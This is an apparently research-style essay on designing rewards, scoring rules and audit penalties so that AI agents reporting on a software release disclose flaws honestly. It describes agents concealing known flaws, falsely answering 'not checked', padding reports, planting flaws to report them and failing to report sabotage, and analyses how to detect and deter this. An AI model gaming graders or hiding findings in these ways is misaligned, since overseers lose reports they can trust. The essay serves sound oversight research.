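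Lyu and Suen trace the problem to *marginal incentives*, their term for how much more a decision is worth to someone in one state of the world than in another. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for any release and 4 for any hold. A release is worth the same to it whether the version is safe or not, so it will always call the version safe. Now suppose it gets 10 points for the release of a safe version, 0 for the release of an unsafe one, and still 4 for a hold. An agent that knows of a serious flaw now earns more by reporting it. If the marginal incentives of sender and reader run in opposite directions, no information gets through, even if the two agree on the best decision in one of the states. The overseer can align them only if it later finds out whether the version was safe.

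### When silence counts as bad news

If the agent can prove what it says, its silence can also be informative. Milgrom (1981) found in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. This is the unravelling argument from the discussion of unaware buyers, and its assumptions matter a great deal for AI reports.

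Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 show their grades, the students who stay silent average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then shows their grades too, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, and so on.

The argument requires that students can prove their grades without penalty and that everyone knows they have grades to show. Even a small penalty stops the unravelling. If grades are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosing one lowers the student's payoff by 0.1, students hide every grade below 0.2. A grader who deducts points for long AI reports creates this kind of penalty.

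Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. According to Smith, Dye's answer was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it.

Suppose a fact's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where higher is better for the sender, and there is a 50% chance that the sender knows it. An informed sender will disclose high values and hide those below some threshold *T*. The reader sees silence from two groups:

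- Uninformed senders, who make up 0.5 of all cases. Their average value is 0.5.
- Informed senders hiding a value below *T*, who make up 0.5*T* of all cases. Their average value is *T*/2.

The average value when a sender stays silent is therefore (0.25 + 0.25*T*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*T*). A sender whose value is exactly *T* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average must equal *T*. That simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, which gives *T* ≈ 0.414. Informed senders hide every value below 0.414, and they account for about 29% of all silences.

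The same calculation for other chances of ignorance shows how little of it a sender needs.

| Chance that the sender knows nothing | Values an informed sender hides |
|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.09 |
| 10% | Below 0.24 |
| 50% | Below 0.41 |
| 90% | Below 0.49 |

Even if 99 in 100 senders are informed, the informed ones can still hide the worst 9% of values, which are usually the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

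An agent that found the flaw can still answer "not checked" on the list of questions about the release. The overseer can make this harder by requiring the agent to run a specific check and comparing its answer with the log. If the log shows that the agent opened the login code and ran the security scan, "not checked" is false. But the log won't show whether the agent understood what it read, so the agent can still pretend that it didn't.

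People don't follow these models very closely. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. But Dye (2017) found in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* that higher damages can make a seller disclose less often. Readers are less sceptical than the models predict. Farina and Leccese saw receivers treat a hidden number as if it were average.

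Readers aren't suspicious enough of omissions, so the scoring rule has to penalize them. But if the rule gives every "not checked" the worst possible score, an agent that really doesn't know has a reason to guess, and the overseer gets a confident but unfounded answer.

### What the overseer gains by committing first

So far, the reader has responded to each report as seemed best at the time. An overseer could instead announce a schedule of rewards before the agent reports. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) shows that, under fairly natural conditions, announcing the rewards first makes no difference to what the informed party (here, the agent) receives, even though the agent would know in advance that candour pays.

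In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants to pay as close as possible to what the professor is worth. The professor may have evidence, such as a journal's decision on a recent paper, and can hide it but not fake it. In 50% of cases the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. In 25% the evidence is good and the professor is worth 90, and in the other 25% it is bad and the professor is worth 30.

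If the dean decides what to pay after seeing the evidence, a professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90, while one with bad evidence hides it. The dean pays 50 to any professor who shows him nothing, because that is the average worth of those professors.

If the dean announces salaries in advance, he must pay at least as much for bad evidence as for silence to get the professor to reveal it. But a professor with bad evidence is worth 30 and one with no evidence is worth 60, so paying more for bad evidence than for silence would move the salaries further from what the professors are worth. The dean does best by paying both 50, which they would get without any announcement.

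Hart and colleagues' theorem is about salaries, though, and an overseer mostly wants information. Suppose the dean promises a salary of 50 for either bad evidence or silence. Hart and colleagues assume that people slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when it pays the same, so the professor would hand over the rejection letter. The dean would learn about the rejection at no extra cost. Without the promise, the professor would expect the dean to pay 30 after seeing the letter, and so would hide it.

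The theorem also depends on everyone wanting as much reward as possible. In another of the paper's examples, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because higher pay would bring duties they dislike. The dean can promise 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence. A professor with bad evidence then discloses it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. This works only if the dean must keep his promise, because once a professor stays silent, the dean knows that the right salary is 60. This exception probably matters little for reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm always treats a higher score as better.

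Hart and colleagues' main result is that a reader who makes the natural inference from silence does as well as one who sets the best possible policy in advance. They therefore argue that judges and juries should be free to draw adverse conclusions from a defendant's silence. By the same reasoning, an overseer has no reason to promise to treat a blank answer as neutral.

### Whether an AI can believe the promise

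During training, it hardly matters whether an agent believes the overseer's promises, because the reports that score best become more common whatever the agent expects. The overseer keeps their commitment by not changing the scoring rule.

When a model already has its own goals and can reason about an offer, it matters whether the model believes the offer. Suppose an admission would leave the model 6 points worse off by its own reckoning, and the company promises a reward worth 8 points. The model expects to gain from admitting only if it thinks the company is more than 75% likely to keep its promise.

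A model would have good reasons to doubt its developer's offers. Developers routinely test models in made-up situations, which may include made-up offers. A model often can't tell its developer from a customer posing as one, no law protects it from fraud, and its developer selected nearly everything it has read. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a policy that an AI company could adopt to try to address these problems.

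The central device is a pair of special markers. The company commits never to intentionally deceive its models in any statement it places between these markers. Only a few designated staff may use the markers, and the company filters the markers out of user input so that outsiders can't make a false promise look official. A compliance officer reviews each use and publishes a quarterly report on whether the company followed the policy. The company also commits not to remove evidence of its violations from the training data, so that models can learn from training how well it has kept its word.

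There are two exceptions. The general text used for a model's early training may contain false statements between the markers, since people will discuss the markers online. The company may also test some models with false statements between the markers, provided it has trained those models to expect this.

The draft is much weaker on compensation. The company says it intends to make up for harm to a model that accepted a fake offer, and it stores the model and the relevant conversation so that it could do so later, but it makes no firm commitment. This is a serious gap for an overseer who wants to reward disclosure, because the model would have to trust a company that hasn't yet decided how to compensate it.

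Forethought calls the draft a rough research note and says it was written in only a few days. Researchers learn a lot from experiments that deceive models, such as the simulated laboratory where Lynch and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro failing to report its sabotage. But every experiment with a fake offer gives later models another reason to doubt a real one. There is no easy solution, but the draft would ban fake offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy, which would rule out some useful tests. Proving that an offer is real is also technically difficult. A model could check a secret string against a published digital fingerprint, but it would need outside tools, and the company could fake what those tools return.

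Two AI agents might be able to give each other better guarantees than a company can give a model. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), each party acts through a program that can read the other's program, and discloses its private information only if the other has made a matching commitment. The paper's example is a country that could avoid a war by proving its strength, but only by admitting inspectors who would also discover its weak point. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war can follow. Conditional disclosure would let it admit them if the other side is already bound not to attack the weak point.

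Something similar could happen with the release if the best proof that the flaw remains is a working attack on it. A supplier's agent might show the attack to a customer's agent only if the customer's agent cannot pass it on. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. They wrote that such abilities were beyond current systems, so the result is a guide to what might be worth building.

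### When the overseer chooses the payoff

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge cannot promise in advance how she will decide, and they rule out payments between her and the prosecutor. An AI developer has much more control because it sets the agent's reward. If that reward doesn't depend on whether the release is approved, the agent has no reason to design weak tests or hide a flaw to get approval.

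Developers can also make things worse by rewarding persuasion without regard to accuracy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade another language model of a given claim. They told the trained model the true state of affairs before it wrote anything, but its reward depended only on how far the reader moved towards the claim. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other readers. The readers were all language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. An overseer who scores reports on how reassuring they sound creates a very similar reward.

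A trained model is precommitted to a rule for what to disclose, in the sense that its developer fixes its weights before it sees the release. But training doesn't select this rule the way the prosecutor chooses his investigation. If the grader keeps responding to reports in the same way, training compares different reports on the same flawed release and reinforces whichever scores best. The agent should therefore end up behaving like a sender who already knows the facts and picks the most advantageous report, which is the case where the sender benefits from hiding bad news.

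Reward points also differ from the dean's salaries because the dean loses money when he overpays, while an overseer loses nothing by giving extra points. The overseer could easily break the pattern in *Evidence Games* by giving 51 points for bad news and 50 for silence. But the overseer has to worry about what the agent learns from the points. If reporting an open flaw earns as much as repairing it, the agent has little reason to repair anything, and if reporting earns more, the agent has a reason to leave flaws in place to report them. One solution is to score the work and the report separately, and to promise that an admission won't lower the score for the work.

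An overseer who gives every report the same reward removes the agent's reason to hide things, but also its reason to look for the flaw or get the answer right. The agent could write "no flaw" without opening any files and still get the same reward. To reward accuracy, the overseer has to compare at least some answers with the truth.

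## Rewarding accurate answers when the truth can be checked

Sometimes an overseer can find out after the review whether the security flaw was still there, for example by paying a security firm to examine the code. In those cases, it makes sense to ask the agent for the probability of a flaw and score that, because a yes or no doesn't show how sure the agent is. If the agent got a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it would do best by answering "no flaw" whether it saw a 12% chance of a flaw or a 49% chance, and most overseers would want to know about a 49% chance.

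### Scoring a stated probability

The obvious scoring method, which gives the agent points equal to the probability it assigned to the true outcome, rewards exaggeration. If the agent reports a 90% chance that the flaw is there, it gets 0.9 points if the flaw is there and 0.1 if it is gone. An agent that believes the chance is 90% can expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 points for saying so, but 0.9 points for claiming to be certain.

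A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state their real belief. Here are two common ones, where *q* is the stated probability that the flaw remains.

| Rule | Score if the flaw remains | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) |
| Brier | −(1 − *q*)² | −*q*² |

The highest score under either rule is zero, for a correct answer given with complete certainty. The overseer can make the scores positive by adding the same number of points to each, without changing the incentives.

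Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability *p* and reports probability *q*. Its expected Brier score is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the score unless *q* equals *p*. The expected logarithmic score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so this score also peaks when the agent reports its belief.

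The rules differ most on confident mistakes. If the agent puts the chance of a flaw at 1% and the flaw is there, it loses 0.98 points under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 0.01%, the losses are 1.0 and 9.2. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a developer using it has to restrict answers to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

An agent in training doesn't need to do this arithmetic. If the flaw remains in 90% of the practice releases that look the same to the agent, reports of 0.9 score best on average, so training reinforces them. The agent scores better still if it learns to tell those releases apart, so this reward also favours using whatever it has noticed.

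### What silence costs

An agent could avoid being scored by leaving the line blank. The overseer can prevent this by scoring a blank as if the agent had stated the overseer's *prior*, the probability the overseer would have given before reading the report. If the flaw survived in 10 of the last 100 releases, a reasonable prior is 0.1.

Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that the flaw remains. Under the logarithmic rule, it faces these scores:

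| The agent's choice | Flaw remains (90% likely) | Flaw is gone (10% likely) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.325 |
| Leave a blank, which counts as 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.083 |

The agent loses 1.758 points by staying silent, so hiding the flaw benefits it only if doing so earns more than that some other way. In the earlier example of a reward for looking successful, a report that left out the flaw earned 6 points more than one that mentioned it, so the agent would still gain by hiding it. To prevent this, the overseer would have to multiply the accuracy score by about 3.5 or stop giving extra reward for good news.

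For any belief *p* and prior *r*, staying silent lowers the expected score by *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)). Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under the Brier rule, the reduction is (*p* − *r*)², or 0.64 in this case.

The cost is zero if the agent knows no more than the overseer. This solves a problem with harsh penalties for "not checked", which push an ignorant agent to guess. The agent still has a reason to look, though. If it doesn't know whether the flaw remains, it can expect −0.325 points on this question, and if it finds out for certain, it gets 0. (The overseer can also go on treating a blank as bad news when deciding whether to release. The prior is only for computing the score.)

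This scheme's weakness is that it barely rewards faint warnings. If the agent thinks the chance of a flaw is 12% and the prior is 10%, staying silent lowers its expected score by only 0.002 points. Even a small reward for a clean-looking report would outweigh that. This hardly matters for a minor flaw, but the overseer may care a lot about a rise from 10% to 12% in the chance that two million customers will lose their data.

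Questions about grave harm therefore need extra weight. The weight would have to be nearly 3,000 to outweigh a 6-point reward for silence, which is a good reason to remove that reward first. A large weight also doesn't make the advantage of saying 12% over saying 10% easier to learn, because it multiplies the chance variation in each score as well. At any weight, it takes about 1,000 practice releases for the average advantage to be as large as the typical chance variation in that average.

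Asking about the warning sign itself often works better. An agent that is 12% sure of data loss may be practically certain that a scan printed a warning about it. If such warnings appear in 10% of releases, an agent that leaves this one out loses about 2.3 points, over a thousand times what it would lose if the question were about data loss.

### When the agent gives a single answer

Language models usually assert things without attaching probabilities, and Friedl and colleagues define honesty for that case. An honest answer is the one that the agent thinks most likely. They give the example of a football referee who trusts his linesmen and earns a reward for every call that a perfect video check later confirms. His best policy is to make the call he thinks most likely to be right, so the reward favours honesty even though the linesmen sometimes mislead him. (If the video check made mistakes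 that he could predict, he might do better by predicting the mistakes.)

Friedl and colleagues also cite a 2014 proof by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule can elicit the most likely value. The proof applies to continuous quantities, such as a length of time. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) points out that when the agent chooses from a fixed list, giving one point for the right choice and none for a wrong one elicits the most likely option.

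Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler also strengthen the negative result, using a fairly simple idea. Suppose two agents estimate how many seconds an update will take a server offline. Both think all times from 0 to 60 seconds are about equally likely, but one has a faint peak at 10 and the other at 50, so their honest answers would be 10 and 50. Because their beliefs are nearly identical, any scoring rule must give both agents nearly the same expected score for any given answer. As the peaks get fainter, the advantage of one answer over the other has to disappear. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler prove that a rule meeting this condition for every pair of answers can't depend on the answer at all, even if beliefs are limited to smooth curves with a single peak.

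The overseer can instead penalise the squared error to elicit the agent's average estimate, or the absolute error to elicit its median. The list of questions for the release avoids the problem by offering ranges, such as "fewer than 100 customers".

Even with a fixed list, a set of honest best guesses can mislead. If the agent thinks each of three problems is 40% likely, it will answer "no" to all three, even though the chance that at least one exists is 78% if they are unrelated.

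### Letting the agent say "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but can't lose any. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

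One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An agent that estimates its answer has a chance *p* of being right expects to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
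| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

This discourages guessing, but it can also reward the silence that an overseer is trying to prevent. If the threshold is 0.9 and the agent thinks the flaw is 60% likely to remain, reporting the flaw would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so the agent does better by writing "I don't know". The same is true whenever the agent puts the chance between 10% and 90%. An overseer who reads "I don't know" can't tell a 60% chance of a serious flaw from a 15% chance. If the agent had been asked for a probability under the logarithmic rule, it would have lost 0.75 points by leaving the answer blank.

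An overseer who prefers plain answers can set different penalties for the two kinds of mistake. If the agent loses 9 points for a missed flaw and only one-ninth of a point for a false alarm, it does best to report a flaw whenever it thinks the chance of one is above 10%, and to answer "no flaw" below that. It then has no reason to stay silent. The overseer has to read "flaw" as "more than 10% likely to be a flaw".

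### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward for both accuracy and honest confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

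The logarithmic rule doesn't work here. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points for giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one of the necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often couldn't know the answer. They trained separate models on 15,000 maths problems. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right.

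| Measure | Reward for right answers only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Passage questions: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Maths: accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Maths: calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other question sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The last two rows are for the models trained on passage questions. The combined reward made stated confidence much more trustworthy with little or no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped far less, lowering the calibration error on passage questions from 0.37 to 0.34. But even with the combined reward, the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues found that models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

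A report can also be well calibrated without being useful. If the flaw survives in 10% of releases, an agent that writes "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer tell which releases have the flaw. Damani and colleagues measured how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained with the combined reward scored 0.69 on the passage questions, which is better than chance but too low for an overseer to rely on to spot individual mistakes.

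Another difficulty is that training can reinforce only the confidence values a model actually produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Damani and colleagues' method, and it stated confidence only in steps of 0.1. A model like this would round a 12% chance of data loss down to 10%.

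Researchers have since tried several changes to the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the training signals for accuracy and confidence. The model attempts each question several times and is penalized by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and a target. The target blends the share of attempts that were right with the result of the current attempt. If the target were only the current result, which is either 0 or 1, this penalty would encourage exaggeration, as the first rule in this section does. Using the share of right attempts reduces that problem, but blending in the current result brings some of it back.

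### Training models to follow a threshold

Getting a single model to adjust to whatever threshold the user states was harder. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the threshold, which He and colleagues traced to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread.

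Suppose the model answers wrongly in half its attempts and answers "I don't know" in the other half. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0. Subtracting the average gives −0.5 and +0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5, gives −1 and +1. With a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but the same steps also give −1 and +1, so the model can't learn from the larger penalty. Most groups in training contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this happened nearly all the time.

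He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties could then have made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training. They tested a model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on eight sets of questions. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

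The model responded to the confidence threshold it was given, but when told to answer only if it was more than 90% sure, it was still right less than 90% of the time. It did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. Averaged over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%, its accuracy was 38 percentage points below the threshold, compared with 39 points for a model trained only to give right answers. The method may therefore be least helpful on subjects a model knows little about.

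A stated probability and a threshold are closely related, as He and colleagues show. The threshold scheme can be scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, without changing the best choice. A model with confidence *q* answers at every threshold below *q*, so its total score over all thresholds is *q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. An overseer can therefore use an honest probability to work out whether the agent would have answered at each threshold, while a single answer shows this for only one.

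### Bringing out facts that a model already holds

A model may also fail to report a fact because it cannot recall it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding right answers improves recall. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed every test question that shared a fact with the training data, so the models couldn't improve by memorising answers.

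Training raised accuracy by about 27% on average relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30% to 46%. Much of this knowledge seems to have been in the models already. Before this training, they could usually reach the same facts within 256 attempts at each question, and the training made the right answers come up on the first attempt.

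For questions that the models had initially got wrong, the researchers also counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 attempts before training. Training fixed about 52% of the questions where it appeared 9 to 16 times, and still fixed 6% to 13% of those where it never appeared. On SimpleQA, the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy and did not really improve, probably because right answers were too rare for training to reinforce.

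These models were failing to recall facts, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were hiding facts they could recall. For the release, the result gives some hope that an accuracy reward could help an agent mention a flaw that it knows enough to recognise but usually overlooks. The result doesn't show that the same reward would overcome a trained habit of concealment. A reward of 1 or 0 also encourages guessing, so an overseer would want to add a penalty for confident errors.

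### When the truth comes late, changes or never arrives

Training requires many scores quickly, but it may take a year for anyone to discover a flaw. The overseer can train on old releases whose flaws people have since found. But some flaws are never found, and a grader may treat a release with an undiscovered flaw as having none. If people eventually find half of all flaws, an agent that is 90% sure of a flaw gets its best expected score by stating 45%, because the scoring rule rewards stating the probability that someone will find the flaw.

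A report can also change the fact it describes. If the agent says that a flaw is 90% likely, the company may repair it before the release. A grader who then checks the released version will find no flaw and give the agent −2.303 points. If the agent had stayed silent, the flaw would probably have remained, and the agent's expected score would have been −2.083. The agent would therefore score worse for an honest report that prevented harm. The overseer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the version that the agent reviewed and checking the answer against it. This is easy with software, but the overseer can't check how customers would have reacted to a release that never happened.

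An agent that can edit the code could also insert a flaw and report it with full confidence. This would score 0, the same as repairing a flaw and reporting that. It is safer to score only facts that were settled before the agent could influence them.

If nobody will ever know the truth, the overseer can compare the answers of several agents. Simply rewarding agreement works poorly, because agents that always write "no flaw" will always agree. An agent that is the only one to notice a subtle flaw would expect to lose points for reporting it.

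Friedl and colleagues point to an alternative, Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Prelec asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. He rewards accurate predictions and also rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 reviewers of a release predict on average that 15% will report a flaw, but 30% do. Those who reported it earn about ln(30/15) = 0.69 points for their answer, while the others earn about ln(70/85) = −0.19. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that those who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than those who don't.

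Prelec's method assumes, among other things, that there are many respondents and that they start from the same prior. Under its assumptions, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the method can reward respondents only for reporting what they believe, even if they are wrong. It also needs them to form their beliefs separately, which copies of one model may not do.

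## Setting penalties for omissions

An accuracy score gives an agent fewer points for staying silent, but the agent will still stay silent if it gains more elsewhere. The overseer could penalise withholding directly, as the respondent in the online discussion about *Bayesian Persuasion* suggested. That should work for open refusals, because a grader can see every blank line. If a blank earns the agent 2 points elsewhere, deducting 3 points for it is enough. But an agent that has found the security flaw can also write "no flaw" or "not checked", and the grader can't deduct anything until someone discovers that the agent knew about the flaw.

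### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the overseer has cut the extra reward for a clean-looking report from 6 points to 2. The overseer also *audits* some reports, checking them against facts obtained independently of the agent, and discovers 5% of omissions this way. An agent that leaves out the flaw gains 2 points every time and loses the penalty in 5% of cases. Leaving it out lowers the agent's expected reward only if 0.05 times the penalty exceeds 2, so the penalty must be more than 40 points. In general, the chance of discovery times the penalty must exceed the gain from the omission.

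The chance of discovering an omission is usually lower than the audit rate. If auditors examine one report in ten and find half of the omissions in those reports, they discover 5% of all omissions.

The condition comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters them equally well and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of an enormous fine. An overseer may find this tempting, because a security firm's audits are expensive and deducting points costs nothing. The assumption also fits training algorithms, which work to raise the average reward. But Becker didn't think real offenders cared only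 about the average outcome. He cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment.

It also matters which reports the overseer audits. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied situations in which others can learn how much a person has only by paying to check. He used this to explain why so many loans are simple debt, where the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender needs to inspect the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The overseer can likewise concentrate audits on the answers that an agent might gain from faking. If half of all reports admit a serious problem, moving every audit to the other half doubles the chance of discovering an omission to 10%, and the penalty needs to exceed only 20.

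### Three ways a heavy penalty backfires

The overseer might apply the 40-point penalty to "not checked" too, because agents could otherwise use that answer to avoid it. An agent that ran out of time before looking for the flaw would then lose 40 points for saying so. If it writes "no flaw" instead, it loses 40 points only if the flaw is there (10% of releases) and an audit finds it (5% of the time). Its average loss is then 0.2 points, so admitting that it didn't check loses it 200 times as many points as making up an answer.

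Heavy penalties also punish agents that don't know they have missed something. An agent may search carefully, overlook the flaw and honestly report that it found none. If a security firm later finds the flaw, the grader can't tell whether the agent missed it or hid it, and deducts 40 points. Training then makes everything the agent did in that attempt a little less likely, including the careful search. If the grader instead uses the log to judge what the agent knew, the agent can avoid the penalty by never opening the login code, since the log would then give no evidence that it knew about the flaw.

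Finally, the agent may resort to *padding*, which means adding trivial or doubtful items to avoid being penalized for an omission. Suppose the grader prefers short reports and deducts 0.1 points for each extra item. If the penalty for an omission is 40 points, the agent does best to mention anything with more than a 0.1/40 = 0.25% chance of counting as one. If it noticed 300 oddities in the code, each with a 0.5% chance, it will list them all, losing 30 points to avoid an expected loss of 60. Only one or two of the 300 are likely to matter, and an overseer who spends a minute on each needs five hours to go through the list.

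Banks face a similar decision about what to report when they monitor customers for money laundering, because regulators can fine them for failing to report a suspicious transaction. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that excessive fines make banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, which can leave investigators with less information even though they receive more reports.

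However, stricter enforcement doesn't always have this effect. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections by the Italian authorities led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two results may be compatible, because an inspection makes discovery more likely, whereas Takáts studied the size of the fine. Together they suggest that an overseer should spend more on audits before raising the penalty.

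### Small rewards along the way

An overseer might try to avoid setting large penalties by rewarding the steps that lead to disclosure, such as opening the login code, running the security scan and adding the result to a draft. Adding such rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

Shaping can teach an agent to collect rewards without finishing its task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move costs 1 point and a move in the right direction earns an extra 3. Going forward and back again nets 1 point, so a cyclist who does this forever eventually earns more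 than the 100 points for arriving. If an overseer gave an agent a point each time it added a risk to its draft, the agent could repeatedly add and delete the same risk to earn more points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number, called a *potential*, to every situation the agent can be in. Writing Φ for the potential, the extra reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ is

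*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If nothing is discounted, γ is 1 and the agent earns the increase in potential, which it has to give back if it returns.

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start of the review, 3 once the agent has found the flaw, 5 once its draft mentions the flaw, and 0 again after it submits any report.

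| Step | Extra reward if the agent discloses | Extra reward if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | +3 | +3 |
| Adds the flaw to the draft | +2 | none |
| Submits the report | −5 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Every potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Both agents start and end in the same place, so if silence earned 2 points more before shaping, it still does afterwards. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based additions always leave the best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) unchanged. They also showed that any other kind of addition can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

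So this kind of shaping can help an agent learn to disclose, but it can't make disclosure more rewarding than omission if it wasn't already. This is because shaping mainly affects where learning starts. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts from different estimates of each action's value. The benefit may therefore be small. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potential-based rewards were less sensitive to how large the designers made them.

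To make disclosure pay, the overseer has to add a reward or penalty that the agent doesn't get back when it submits the report.

### What large, rare penalties do to learning

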